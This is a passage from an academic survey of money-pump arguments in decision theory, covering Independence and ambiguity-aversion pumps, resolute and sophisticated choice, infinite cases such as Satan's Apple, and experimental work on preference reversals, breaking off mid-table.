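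The contestant accepts the swap after either result. But before the toss, their chances are the same with or without the swap: a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. They can foresee that they will pay $2,000 for no benefit, so they will pay $1,000 in advance to stop the host from offering the swap.

Expected utility theory also rules out a milder violation, in which the contestant prefers $1 million to the coin toss but is indifferent between them when both depend on the die. Gustafsson turns this into the stronger violation by reducing the $1 million slightly. The contestant still prefers $999,000 to the coin toss, but now prefers the coin toss when both depend on the die. This step assumes that their preferences are complete and transitive, so it depends partly on the disputed pump against the professor.

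### A best policy, and a change of mind

Unlike the scholar in the dean's office, the contestant can rank all three policies in the Independence Money Pump. They rank refusing both offers first, paying second, and refusing to pay but then swapping third. So if they choose a policy before the roll, they don't need a special rule for cycles or a way of drawing lots.

But they will want to change the policy later. Before the roll, they want to turn down the $1 million if the host offers it, but after rolling a 3, they want to take it. The roll changes which of their two comparisons applies, not their tastes. At both times, they would rather have $1 million than a coin toss for $3 million.

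This conflict arises only if the contestant treats the roll and the coin toss as a single one-in-three chance. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* makes this assumption explicit in its account of Allais's choices. A contestant who judged the stages separately could favor swapping from the start, even though they would choose differently between two one-stage lotteries with the same chances. They would refuse to pay the host and then willingly take the $1 million.

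### Machina's defense

Lotito describes an argument for Independence that Howard Raiffa gave in 1968. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. At 9:00 you will draw a ball. If it is orange, you get some prize. If it is white, you choose at 9:05 between $1 million and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. At 8:55, someone asks you to announce what you would choose after a white ball. Raiffa's argument depends on two questions:

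- After drawing a white ball, would your choice depend on what an orange ball would have paid?
- Would your announcement at 8:55 differ from your choice at 9:05?

If you answer no to both, you can't make Allais's choices. The two options at 9:05 are the same whether an orange ball pays $1 million or nothing, so your announcement must be the same in both cases.

The contestant answers no to the first question and yes to the second, so the host can make money from them. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends people who give the opposite answers. In his view, a risk that someone has already run can still matter to what they choose next, even though it is over.

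After rolling a 3, Machina's contestant therefore doesn't compare $1 million with a coin toss. They still count the one-in-three chance they had of rolling 5 or 6 and getting nothing, so they compare these prospects:

| Choice | Chance of rolling 5 or 6, already past | What was at stake otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | One in three, for nothing | Two-in-three chance of $1 million |
| Keep the ticket | One in three, for nothing | One-in-three chance of $3 million, one-in-three chance of nothing |

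These are the same prospects they compared before the roll, and they still prefer to keep the ticket. They can predict this when the host asks for $1,000, so they refuse to pay. They never act against their preferences, and they keep their attitude to risk.

The drawback is that Machina has to give up separability. A second contestant, who would have won $1 million by rolling a 5 or 6, also rolls a 3 and now has the same options as the first. This contestant may well take the money, though, because keeping the ticket would mean having given up a certain $1 million.

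Machina's example of the mother who respects a coin toss after it has landed suggests that such differences can be reasonable. Bradley and Stefánsson note in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that preferences for fairness raise problems like those raised by caution about risk. But it is easier to see why the mother should care about fair chances once the toss is over than why the contestant should care about a roll of 5 that didn't happen.

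*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) makes the dispute depend on that question. It argues that if people value certain patterns of chances for their own sake, and not just for the prizes they might bring, their behavior in such trees doesn't show that they are irrational. That would help a contestant who values having faced the better gamble, but not one who cares only about what they take home.

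Machina's rule also raises the problem of how far back to count. *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences* (Border and Segal, 1994) considers agents who follow the rule and whose preferences change smoothly as the chances change. It proves that after an unlikely event, such an agent's preferences are close to those of an expected utility maximizer, and that they become arbitrarily close as the event's probability approaches zero. If an event had a one-in-a-million chance, what the agent does afterward changes the original gamble very little. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, and expected utility corresponds to a straight line.

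Most people's present circumstances were very unlikely twenty years ago. If the contestant counts every risk they have run since then, they might have almost none of their unusual caution left for the game show, but they need some reason to count only from when the host announced his offers.

### McClennen's resolute contestant

McClennen's resolute contestant plans before the roll to refuse both offers, and so keeps the ticket, as Machina's contestant does. Lotito therefore treats the two approaches as substantially equivalent.

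Machina's and McClennen's views would differ if the contestant slept through the announcement and woke after the roll. Machina's contestant could still take account of the risk they had run while asleep. McClennen's contestant would have no plan to follow and would presumably take the $1 million.

McClennen's approach faces the same objections to resoluteness that the scholar faced at the last node, but the contestant's plan has more in its favor. The contestant ranked it above every alternative and knew when making it that they might roll a 3, so the roll isn't the kind of surprise that usually gives people a reason to reconsider.

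It does, however, remove the reason they gave for wanting the larger prize. They went for $3 million because they might have ended up with nothing whichever option they chose. After a roll of 3, they can be certain of $1 million, and they say they care most about certainty. A contestant who still keeps the ticket has to justify it with a reason that no longer applies.

### The two urns

In the contestant's problem, everyone knows the chances. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known chances over bets with unknown ones. Daniel Ellsberg described it in 1961 with two urns of red and black balls. The bettor knows that half the balls in one urn are red, but doesn't know how many are red in the other. Someone will draw a ball from each urn, and a winning ticket pays $100.

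Many bettors would rather bet on the known urn than the unknown one, whether they are betting on red or on black. No exact probabilities fit these preferences if the bettor only wants the best chance of winning. Red and black would each need a chance below 50% in the unknown urn, but one of them must come up.

Elga and Gustafsson give a medical example that makes ambiguity aversion easier to sympathize with. A patient can choose a well-studied procedure that cures half of patients and kills the rest, or one of two new procedures. Exactly one of the new procedures would work, but nobody has any idea which. Someone who prefers the well-studied procedure to either new one is averse to ambiguity.

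### How news about the urns reverses a preference

Elga and Gustafsson argue that an exploiter can pump such people by offering them information. Suppose the bettor will learn whether the two balls are the same color, but not what color they are. The tickets pay as follows:

| Ticket | Both red | Both black | Known red, unknown black | Known black, unknown red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, known urn | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
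| Red, unknown urn | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Black, known urn | $0 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black, unknown urn | $0 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

The argument for a reversal has four steps:

1. At the start, the bettor prefers the known urn for both red and black.
2. If the balls match, the two red tickets pay in exactly the same cases, so the bettor has no reason to prefer either. The same is true of the two black tickets.
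3. If the balls differ, red from the known urn pays exactly when black from the unknown urn does. Black from the known urn pays exactly when red from the unknown urn does.
4. Suppose that, after learning that the balls differ, the bettor still prefers black from the known urn to black from the unknown urn. By step 3, they must now prefer red from the unknown urn to red from the known urn. If they don't still have that preference for black, they find black from the unknown urn at least as good.

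So for at least one color, the bettor starts out preferring the known urn but will find the unknown urn at least as good after either answer. They can predict this before they learn anything.

The reason is that the news makes the known urn ambiguous too. Suppose a fraction *q* of the balls in the unknown urn are red. The chance that the known urn's ball is red changes from one-half to *q* if the bettor learns that the balls match, and to 1 − *q* if the bettor learns that they differ. Since the bettor has no idea what *q* is, either answer makes a known chance unknown. A bettor who judges tickets by their worst possible chance would value the known red ticket at $50 before the news and at nothing after it.

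### Paying not to know

Suppose the reversal affects red. The bettor holds a red ticket from the known urn, and the ticket carries a $1 fee whether or not it wins. An exploiter offers to leave them alone for another $1. If they refuse, he will tell them whether the balls match, then offer to swap their ticket for a no-fee red ticket from the unknown urn.

After either answer, the bettor finds the unknown urn at least as good, and the swap saves them $1, so they would accept it. If they refuse to pay, they therefore end up with the unknown ticket. If their preference for the known ticket is worth more than $2, they would rather keep it and pay $2 in fees, so they pay the second dollar. They could have kept the known ticket for $1 by refusing everything.

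Elga and Gustafsson's proof needs these assumptions:

- The bettor's preferences are complete and transitive, both before and after the news.
- The bettor knows which offers will come and how the news will affect their preferences, and doesn't change how they rank the possible winnings.
- After learning something, the bettor compares tickets only by what they pay in the cases that remain possible.
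- The bettor prefers any ticket to the same ticket with a fee, and has some margin in their preference for the known urn.
- The bettor chooses rationally wherever they can arrive by rational choices, and uses backward induction there.

The list doesn't include any particular theory of ambiguity, or any way of representing uncertain beliefs with numbers. That makes the argument more general than earlier ones, such as Teddy Seidenfeld's in 1988, which needed a stronger form of backward induction. The argument doesn't cover bettors who can't compare the known and unknown tickets, but Elga and Gustafsson refer to Gustafsson's separate argument against such gaps in preferences. It also doesn't cover people who use ambiguity only to break exact ties, since they would never pay to avoid it.

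The third assumption, which Elga and Gustafsson call Learning Elimination, is the one Machina's defense would reject. They support it with the example of a lottery that draws a number from 1 to 500. If you learn that the winning number is either 5 or 18, you need to consider only what your tickets pay if 5 wins and what they pay if 18 wins. This seems right however little you know about how the lottery works. A bettor who follows Machina would have to say that what a ticket pays if 200 wins might still matter.

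### Does a policy chosen in advance help?

Suppose the bettor instead compares whole policies before hearing any news. These are the most important ones:

| Policy | Both red | Both black | Known red, unknown black | Known black, unknown red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | $98 | −$2 | $98 | −$2 |
| Refuse everything | $99 | −$1 | $99 | −$1 |
| Refuse to pay, then always swap | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
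| Refuse to pay, then swap only if the balls match | $100 | $0 | $99 | −$1 |

The last policy is best. It dominates refusing everything, because when the balls match, the two red tickets are equivalent and swapping saves the fee. The bettor also prefers it to always swapping, since they prefer the known ticket, even with its fee, to the unknown ticket.

So a bettor who picks the best policy and carries it out pays nothing to make the exploiter leave. They have to act against their later preference only if the balls differ, by keeping the known ticket and its $1 fee. This doesn't refute Elga and Gustafsson, who assume that the bettor will follow whatever preferences they have at the time of the later choice. But it shows that ambiguity aversion leads to a loss only when combined with that assumption.

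Economists have also tried to prevent such reversals by restricting the beliefs an agent starts with. For agents who judge each option by the worst probability distribution in a set, Epstein and Schneider proposed a condition called rectangularity. The set must include every combination of the probabilities the agent considers possible for what news will come and those it considers possible after each piece of news. The agent can then plan by working backward without later wanting to change the plan.

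In the two-urn case, however, rectangularity would remove the preference it was supposed to protect. Whether the bettor learns that the balls match or that they differ, the chance of red from the known urn could then be anything. Combining these possibilities freely makes that chance completely uncertain even before the news, so the bettor has no reason to prefer the known urn. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) found that a different approach, the smooth ambiguity model, avoids such conflicts in fewer situations than one might expect.

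### Rules that lose their appeal after the data arrive

Statisticians face the same problem when they choose a rule before seeing their data. In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, Lim and Park (2026) give the example of a regulator that publishes a rule for approving drugs, then rejects a drug whose trial results meet all its conditions. They ask when someone who chose the best rule in advance will still want to follow it after seeing the data.

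Choosing the policy with the best worst-case average can go very badly. Suppose a trial gives the right answer about a drug 99% of the time. Approving a drug that works gains 1, approving one that doesn't loses 1, and rejecting a drug gains or loses nothing. A regulator who chooses this way has to reject the drug whatever the trial shows, because any rule that sometimes approves it would lose something on average if the drug didn't work, while always rejecting loses nothing.

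After a favorable trial, almost any regulator would want to abandon this rule. Lim and Park explain why with a result about "least favorable" priors, the starting beliefs that would make the regulator's problem hardest. They prove that someone who started with such beliefs and updated them on the data would still find the worst-case rule best. In the invented case, that person thought before the trial that the drug had at most a 1% chance of working. A regulator who finds this belief absurd has no good reason to follow the rule once the results are in.

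The regulator could instead minimize the largest regret, meaning how much worse they do than if they had known whether the drug worked. This rule approves the drug only after a favorable trial, and its average regret is 0.01 whether or not the drug works. After either trial result, anyone who initially gave the drug between a 1% and a 99% chance of working would still want to follow the rule. But Lim and Park find that in many practical settings, reasonable researchers may want to abandon rules that minimize the largest regret.

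In their remedy, a researcher decides how likely each set of results is and chooses any method for judging actions after seeing the data. The researcher then scores each rule by averaging those later judgments, weighted by how likely the results are. After seeing the data, the researcher will still want to follow the rule with the best score.

This removes the conflict by letting the later judgments override the earlier ones, so it doesn't protect the bettor with the two urns. If the bettor judges each ticket by its lowest possible chance of winning, every available ticket will seem worthless once they learn whether the balls match, so they would still pay the exploiter $1 not to tell them.

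### Rebuilding a range of probabilities

In *The Price of Relearning*, Yanç (2026) examines a reversal that can happen even when every update is statistically sound. Suppose a retailer thinks the chance of high demand is between 30% and 70%. A new product would earn $100 if demand is high and lose $100 if it is low, while the existing one earns $30 either way. The retailer judges each option by its worst case. It then receives a good market signal, which has an 80% chance of appearing if demand is high and a 20% chance if it is low.

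Updating each probability in the original range gives a range of about 63% to 90%. Many organizations instead build a new range around their latest estimate, which here is 80%. Yanç supposes that this new range is 70% to 90%.

| Range after the good signal | Worst-case value of the new product | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Updated from the original range | $26.32 | Existing product |
| Built afresh | $40 | New product |

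Before the signal, the retailer would have chosen to keep the existing product whatever happened, because switching after a good signal would be worth only $28.60 in the worst case. After the signal and the rebuilding, the retailer wants to switch.

An exploiter could charge the retailer $1 to stop offering the new product. The retailer foresees the switch and prefers a certain $29 to a plan worth $28.60, so it pays for something it could have kept for free. The loss comes from replacing the standard that the retailer used to make the plan, much as the Russian nobleman's losses came from his change of politics. Caution isn't the cause, because a cautious retailer that updated its original range would keep the existing product without paying anyone.

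Rebuilding changes the decision only when the existing product's earnings fall between the two worst-case values. The retailer would switch with either range if the existing product earned $20, and with neither if it earned $50.

Yanç also shows that organizations can't easily avoid rebuilding their range if they want new data to narrow it. In the original range, the highest odds of high demand are about 5.4 times the lowest. The good signal multiplies both by four, so updating leaves that ratio unchanged, while rebuilding the range lowers it to about 3.9. Yanç proves that a method of building ranges can agree with ordinary updating for every possible piece of evidence only if it always keeps the same spread around the central estimate, measured as a ratio of odds. A retailer that wants the spread to shrink as evidence accumulates must therefore sometimes judge an old plan by a new range.

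## What happens when the offers never end?

Suppose the dean meets a lecturer who holds contract A, has orderly preferences and likes money. The dean offers the lecturer a $1 bonus at 12:00, another dollar at 12:30, another at 12:45, and so on, halving the gap each time, so that he makes infinitely many offers before 1:00. If the lecturer refuses an offer, the dean stops and the lecturer keeps the bonuses accepted so far. If the lecturer never refuses, they have to return every dollar at 1:00 and pay $20 more.

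Gustafsson calls an arrangement like this the Infinite Money Pump.

| Policy | The lecturer ends with |
|---|---|
| Refuse the first offer | A |
| Accept one offer, then refuse | A, plus $1 |
| Accept *n* offers, then refuse | A, plus $*n* |
| Accept every offer | A, less $20 |

Stopping after *n* + 1 offers dominates stopping after *n*, because it pays a dollar more. Refusing the first offer dominates accepting them all. Every policy in the tree is therefore dominated, which can't happen when there are finitely many policies.

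As with the statistician whose loss was whatever number they picked, we can't criticize the lecturer just for following a dominated policy.

### Can it be rational to accept every offer?

Some critics think the Infinite Money Pump shows that money-pump arguments prove too much. Each offer adds a dollar, so it seems the lecturer should accept them all and lose $20. If reasonable preferences can lead to a sure loss, the scholar's sure loss is no evidence against cyclic preferences.

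Gustafsson replies with a proof by contradiction. Suppose rationality requires the lecturer to accept every offer. At 12:00, a lecturer who looks ahead can predict that they will accept all the later offers. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to a $20 loss, while refusing it costs nothing, so they should refuse, which contradicts the supposition.

To show that accepting every offer isn't even permitted, he uses a more cautious rule, preventative backward induction. It forbids an option if later rational choices could lead to a worse ending than any they could lead to after the alternative. If accepting every offer were permitted, accepting the first could lead to the $20 loss, while refusing it leads only to A. The rule would then forbid accepting the first offer, again a contradiction.

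But similar reasoning rules out every stopping point, if the lecturer expects to choose rationally at every node. Suppose they would refuse the tenth offer, keeping $9. Refusing makes sense only if accepting would lead to the loss, so they must expect to accept every offer from the eleventh on. But at the eleventh offer, their choice would then be between keeping $10 and losing $20, and they would refuse. So backward induction yields no consistent stopping point. Gustafsson acknowledges that it is unclear how the method could start without a last node, and he uses it only to rule out accepting every offer.

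That answers this version of the objection, because wherever the lecturer stops, they only pass up a gain, and Gustafsson doesn't count that against an agent.

### Walking away with the original contract

Gustafsson adds an opening offer to show why stopping at the first opportunity can't be a general rule. Suppose the dean first offers to leave at once if the lecturer pays him $10. If the lecturer refuses, the dean makes the same endless series of offers as before, with the same $20 loss for accepting them all. A lecturer who stopped at the first opportunity would now pay $10 to keep contract A.

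Gustafsson tentatively suggests that the lecturer should refuse to pay and then walk away with A. They should act only on a reason they would still find convincing at the later nodes. Not wanting to pay for what they can keep is a good reason to refuse the opening offer. Any reason to go further would support either accepting every offer or stopping at an arbitrary point.

For example, the lecturer might plan to stop after a googolplex of offers, an enormous but finite number. Gustafsson asks why they would care about that number once they reached it, since they would prefer to go on for another googolplex. Picking the number at random at the start has the same problem.

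He thinks it would be better to randomize at every offer. If the lecturer refuses each offer with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance that they never stop is zero, and they collect $999 on average. But any lower probability, such as 1 in 2,000, would be better still, so there is no best probability either. The lecturer also has to stop when the result is to refuse, and Gustafsson warns that they may be tempted to roll the dice again.

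Walking away with A also has a problem, because the advice depends on when the story starts. Suppose the dean took $10 from the lecturer yesterday. Today he first offers to give it back, then makes the endless $1 offers. Compared with what they had before he took the money, the lecturer can end up $10 down, even, $1 up, $2 up and so on, or $20 down if they accept everything. These are the same endings, in the same order, as in the version with the opening payment. But if the lecturer walks away with what they have now, the dean keeps the $10.

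Gustafsson accepts separability, so it is hard to see how he could recommend continuing in one case and stopping in the other. The suggestion also becomes less attractive as the bonuses grow. If each offer were worth $1 million, few people would leave with nothing just because every other stopping point was arbitrary.

### Satan's Apple

The dean's series ends at the first refusal. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) describes a harder case, in which refusing one offer has no effect on the others. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She can take any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave Eden. Above all, Eve wants to stay, and after that she wants as much apple as possible.

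Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, supposes that the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to Eve, and that leaving Eden is worth −10.

| Pieces Eve takes | Value to Eve |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The first | 0.5 |
| The first two | 0.75 |
| The first ten | About 0.999 |
| All of them | 1 − 10 = −9 |

Satan points out that Eve should take the first piece whatever she does about the rest. If she takes finitely many others, she can have this one without penalty. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway and may as well have more apple. The same argument applies to every other piece, so she takes them all.

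If Eve has to choose her whole list of pieces at once, Arntzenius and colleagues think she can reject this argument. They compare her choice to choosing an outfit. If your green pants go best with everything else you own, and you have finitely many outfits, then the best outfit includes the green pants. That inference requires a best outfit, but Eve has no best list, because she can improve any finite list by adding another piece. She can therefore leave out a piece even though adding it would improve her list.

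If Eve decides piece by piece, the result depends on whether she can control her later choices. If she binds herself to take the first million pieces and no more, she stays in Eden with almost the whole apple, though she would have done slightly better by binding herself to take one more piece.

Now suppose she can't bind herself and is sure that taking one piece doesn't affect whether she takes the others. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece. Planning to stop after a million doesn't help, because when Satan offers the next piece, she still does better by taking it.

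Replacing Eve with infinitely many advisors makes this easier to accept. Each advisor sits in a separate cubicle and decides whether to take one piece of the apple for her. Advisor 37 wants only what is best for Eve and can't affect the other advisors. Whatever the others choose, she is better off if advisor 37 takes piece 37. Every advisor can reason this way, so they take all the pieces and Eve is expelled from Eden.

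Gustafsson says his argument doesn't assume that people can bind themselves or influence their later choices. But it does assume that a refusal ends the offers. If Eve expects to take all the later pieces and refuses the first, she ends up outside Eden with only half the apple. Taking every piece is therefore consistent with looking ahead, and his proof doesn't rule it out.

### Good bets that add up to a sure loss

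A series of bets devised by Vann McGee, which Arntzenius and colleagues also discuss, produces the same problem with money alone. Someone will toss a fair coin until it lands tails. Before the first toss, they offer an endless series of bets, starting with these four:

| First tails | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | All the bets together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | +$3 | −$4 | $0 | $0 | −$1 |
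| Toss 2 | $0 | +$9 | −$10 | $0 | −$1 |
| Toss 3 | $0 | $0 | +$21 | −$22 | −$1 |
| Never | −$1 | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$1 |

The chance that the coin never lands tails is zero, so Bet 1 is worth $1.50 on average. Bet 2 is worth

¼ × $9 − ½ × $4 = $0.25

and each later bet is worth half as much as the one before. The first four together are worth about $1.94 on average. But someone who accepts every bet loses a dollar however the coin lands, because each win comes with a loss on the next bet that is a dollar larger.

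Refusing every bet would have cost nothing, so in a money-pump argument this loss would be a sign of irrationality. Gustafsson says that agents who follow expected utility theory avoid exploitation in infinite series if they use foresight. That doesn't seem true here for someone who values every dollar equally and is sure that accepting one bet won't affect their other choices.

One could block this example by denying that a rational person can value money without limit, though Arntzenius and colleagues would rather not impose that restriction. That restriction wouldn't help Eve, since all the apple in her story is worth only 1 to her. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases. A defender of money pumps can accept this and still use finite pumps against the scholar.

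### Should we blame someone who can't bind themselves?

Arntzenius and colleagues think Eve has done nothing irrational. They write that people in her position are "punished, not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind."

Meacham objects that this excuses too much. Giving Eve a way to bind herself would add options and so create a different decision problem. It wouldn't make a theory's advice any better in the original one. He points out that being omniscient would help too, but we don't ignore a theory's bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

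He accepts the excuse only if no theory could have saved Eve without her binding herself, and he thinks some could. His example is cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to act according to the complete strategy that is best by the agent's initial beliefs and values. Eve can do this without binding herself or even having made a plan.

Because Eve has no best strategy, Meacham lets her use any that comes close enough. He acknowledges that his theory therefore permits her to stop but doesn't require it. Taking the first thousand pieces is close enough, and so is taking the first thousand and one. Every piece is part of some acceptable strategy, so Eve could take them all without ever making a forbidden choice. To be safe, she has to settle on one strategy and keep to it, as she would under McClennen's resolute choice.

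The scholar in the upfront pump might try to use Eve's excuse, since binding would have saved their $20 too. But a single ranking of the three jobs would also have protected the scholar, whereas Eve already has a single ranking of her possible endings. To avoid the loss by changing her preferences, she would have to stop wanting more apple or stop caring about Eden. It is therefore more reasonable to blame the scholar's preferences than hers.

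Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, thinks Eve's preferences are at fault in one version of the story. Starting at 12:00, Satan offers Eve pieces of the apple in exchange for leaving Eden earlier. For half the apple, she has to leave at 1:30 instead of staying forever. For the next quarter, she has to leave at 1:15, and so on, until at 1:00 she has the apple and no time left. Kowalczyk finds it plausible to blame Eve for giving up so much of her remaining time for ever smaller slivers. If she instead loses Eden all at once, he blames the endlessly improving set of options, and he thinks giving up money-pump arguments altogether would be an overreaction.

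### A stopping point chosen in advance

A lecturer who chooses a policy at the start can still avoid the dean's $20 charge. No undominated policy is available, but they can rule out accepting everything and choose another policy, such as accepting a million offers and refusing the next. If they carry it out, they leave with $1 million, though they can't explain why they chose a million offers instead of a million and one.

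How much this matters depends on what they give up by stopping. Eve can never get more than 1 from the apple, and ten pieces already bring her within a thousandth of that. Arntzenius and colleagues say that "pick a large number" is useful advice when there is such a limit. The dean's dollars have no limit, so any number the lecturer picks is tiny compared with others available. In that case, Arntzenius and colleagues would only rank the choices, with $2 better than $1 and $3 better than $2.

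Kowalczyk discusses John Pollock's view that any choice is permissible in such problems, and Roy Sorensen's objection that adding infinitely many better options doesn't make taking $1 as rational as taking $2. Kowalczyk prefers to call these problems rational dilemmas, in which no choice is permissible. Updateless decision theory doesn't settle the matter either, since no policy here has the highest expected utility.

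The difficulty can arise even without an endless series of steps. In another of Kowalczyk's examples, a person names how many days they will spend in Paradise, and can then pay a small price to add one more day. Someone who names 100 will pay for 101, which they could have named for free. A person who decides in advance never to pay avoids this, but if they named ten days, they still do much worse than the person who named 100 and paid.

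An arbitrary stopping point is also hard to justify keeping to once the lecturer reaches it. After a million offers, they could accept one more, stop there, and be a dollar better off. They could postpone stopping in this way a thousand times without harm. They lose the $20 only if they do it every time, so no single acceptance causes the loss.

Occasional weakness therefore does the lecturer little harm. With an even chance of giving in each time they meant to refuse, they would still be certain to stop eventually, and would collect one extra dollar on average. Occasional weakness is worse for Eve, because Satan keeps offering her pieces after she refuses. Even a one in ten million chance of taking each later piece, independent of the others, would make her certain to take infinitely many, a point Arntzenius and colleagues credit to Jamie Dreier.

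## Do people choose trade by trade, and can they be pumped?

The scholar, the law professor and the game show contestant are all invented, with preferences chosen to make the pumps work. To pump a real person, an experimenter first has to find someone whose answers conflict. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that a pair of simple bets often produces such a conflict.

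Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, describes a pair of bets used in several experiments. The safe bet has a 35-in-36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The long shot has an 11-in-36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85 on average. Subjects say which bet they would rather play, then name the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The experimenter makes a random offer, and the subject sells at that offer if it is at least the price they named, so naming a false price can only hurt them.

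In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment with real payoffs, subjects chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot in 32% of cases, and did the opposite in only 5%. Psychologists call the more common pattern preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people who have to name a price start from the prize and don't reduce it enough for the low chance of winning. The economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit this work in 1979, but found even more reversals among subjects playing for money than among subjects paid a fixed fee.

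### Trading against inconsistent answers

Suppose a subject values the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $3, but chooses the safe bet when offered both. An experimenter who holds the subject to these answers can make three trades:

| Trade | Subject gives up | Subject receives | Answer behind the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | Long shot | Values the long shot at $5 |
| 2 | Long shot | Safe bet | Chose the safe bet |
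| 3 | Safe bet | $3 | Values the safe bet at $3 |

The subject has lost $2, the difference between the two prices, without playing either bet.

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, and Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, traded against subjects with inconsistent valuations. According to Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Chu and Chu made these subjects go through losing cycles of trades. When the subjects faced the same bets again and lost money each time they were inconsistent, they quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. They also avoided the loss when they moved on to new pairs of bets.

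Because the trades were compulsory, these experiments don't show that people would enter a money pump voluntarily. The table assumes that the subject would both buy and sell at each price, but people usually ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. Someone who wouldn't sell the long shot for less than $5 might refuse to buy it at that price, in which case the first trade wouldn't happen.

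The subjects also couldn't protect themselves with a policy of refusing the last trade. They could only change their answers, which is the kind of change the money-pump argument supports. But people can learn to avoid an answer that loses them money whether or not it was irrational, so their learning doesn't show whether the argument is right.

Loomes and colleagues report that a later experiment by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found fewer reversals even in hypothetical choices where nobody could take the subjects' money, including choices about the chance of seeing a grizzly bear. In 2007 Cherry and Shogren got similar results by explaining money pumps with made-up examples, so subjects could learn without losing anything. Mainly, people put lower prices on long shots, even outside these paired comparisons. They may have become more consistent because they learned that they were overpricing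 long shots.

### Markets without an exploiter

Loomes and colleagues think that, outside the laboratory, people meet obvious money pumps mainly in confidence tricks. They suggest that people protect themselves more with simple rules, such as not answering unsolicited offers, than with consistent preferences. Such a rule is a policy in the sense used here, and works much like the scholar's policy of refusing everything.

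Ordinary markets might still make people more consistent, by making bids that are too high or too low costly. Preference reversals did become less common in earlier experiments with repeated auctions, but Loomes and colleagues suspected that subjects were partly copying earlier prices. In many of these experiments, the second-lowest asking price set the market price, so most sellers had asked for more. Sellers who move toward the market price lower their asking prices, especially for long shots, whose value is harder to judge. Reversals then become rarer even if nobody has corrected a mistake.

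When Loomes and colleagues controlled for this effect, the gap between buying and selling prices still shrank with repetition, but preference reversal did not. So people seem to learn quickly when an exploiter takes their money within minutes, but they don't reliably learn the same thing from ordinary trading.

### Are these people's preferences cyclic?

A preference reversal combines one choice with two prices, so although it resembles a cycle, it differs from the scholar's cycle, which consists entirely of choices between jobs. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) conclude in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* that intransitive choices are not the main cause of preference reversals.

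Some apparent cycles are also errors. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, gave people the same choices more than once and used their inconsistent answers to estimate how often they made errors. Few people repeated a cyclic pattern, and the results were consistent with everyone's underlying preferences being transitive.

Random errors alone can explain why 32% of answers conflict in one direction and 5% in the other only if people make more errors on some questions than on others. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz find that a model in which people have stable preferences but make errors fits the data well when payments reward honest answers.

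If stable cycles are this rare, a dean who offers only swaps between jobs will find few people to exploit. Someone who can get people to name prices and then hold them to those prices is more likely to exploit them.

### Deciding before and after the dice

Other experiments test people who share the contestant's attitude to risk. They prefer a sure prize to a gamble, but prefer the gamble when both become less likely. This gives them a reason to choose one policy in advance and then depart from it.

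In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect* (1998), Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden tested four principles of choice over time with real money, giving different decision trees to different groups. They found that people violated timing independence, the principle that someone should choose the same way whether they commit before a chance event or decide after it.

Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005), in *Are bygones bygones?*, tested separability. Their 377 subjects each faced one real task, ending in a choice between £8 for sure and an 80% chance of £14. One group chose immediately. The others first had to survive a risk by picking squares on a screen:

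| Group | What came before the choice | Chance of reaching the choice | People who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier risk | Nothing | 100% | 48 |
| One earlier risk | Pick one of eight squares, six of which lose | 25% | 50 |
| Six earlier risks | Pick six of eight squares one by one, one of which loses | 25% | 46 |

On Machina's view, the survivors should still take into account the risk they ran, and so should gamble more often than the first group. A rival idea was that survivors would feel lucky and play safe. Neither effect was detectable. About half of all subjects gambled, and the small differences between groups were well within the range expected by chance.

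Fewer than 50 people made a choice in two of the groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A difference between two groups would have to be about 20 percentage points to be detectable. Still, the two experiments together suggest that many people, like the original contestant, ignore past risks and depart from the best plan, a combination the host can exploit.

How people combine risks may also be part of the explanation. A later experiment, *When Allais meets Ulysses*, gave the same subjects several versions of such problems and found that the size of the probabilities affects whether people treat a series of risks as equivalent to a single risk.

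### Sorting people into types

Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, tried to identify how each of 50 students at the University of York made decisions. In one of their decision trees, the student can stop at once and get a 25% chance of £31 and a 75% chance of £1. If they go on, they have a 25% chance of reaching a second choice and a 75% chance of getting nothing. At the second choice, they can take £30 or an 80% chance of £50.

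Consider someone who prefers £30 for sure to an 80% chance of £50. At the start, however, this person likes a 20% chance of £50 best, stopping at once second, and a 25% chance of £30 least. The three types then behave differently:

| Type | What they do | What that gives them | What they would pay to play |
|---|---|---|---|
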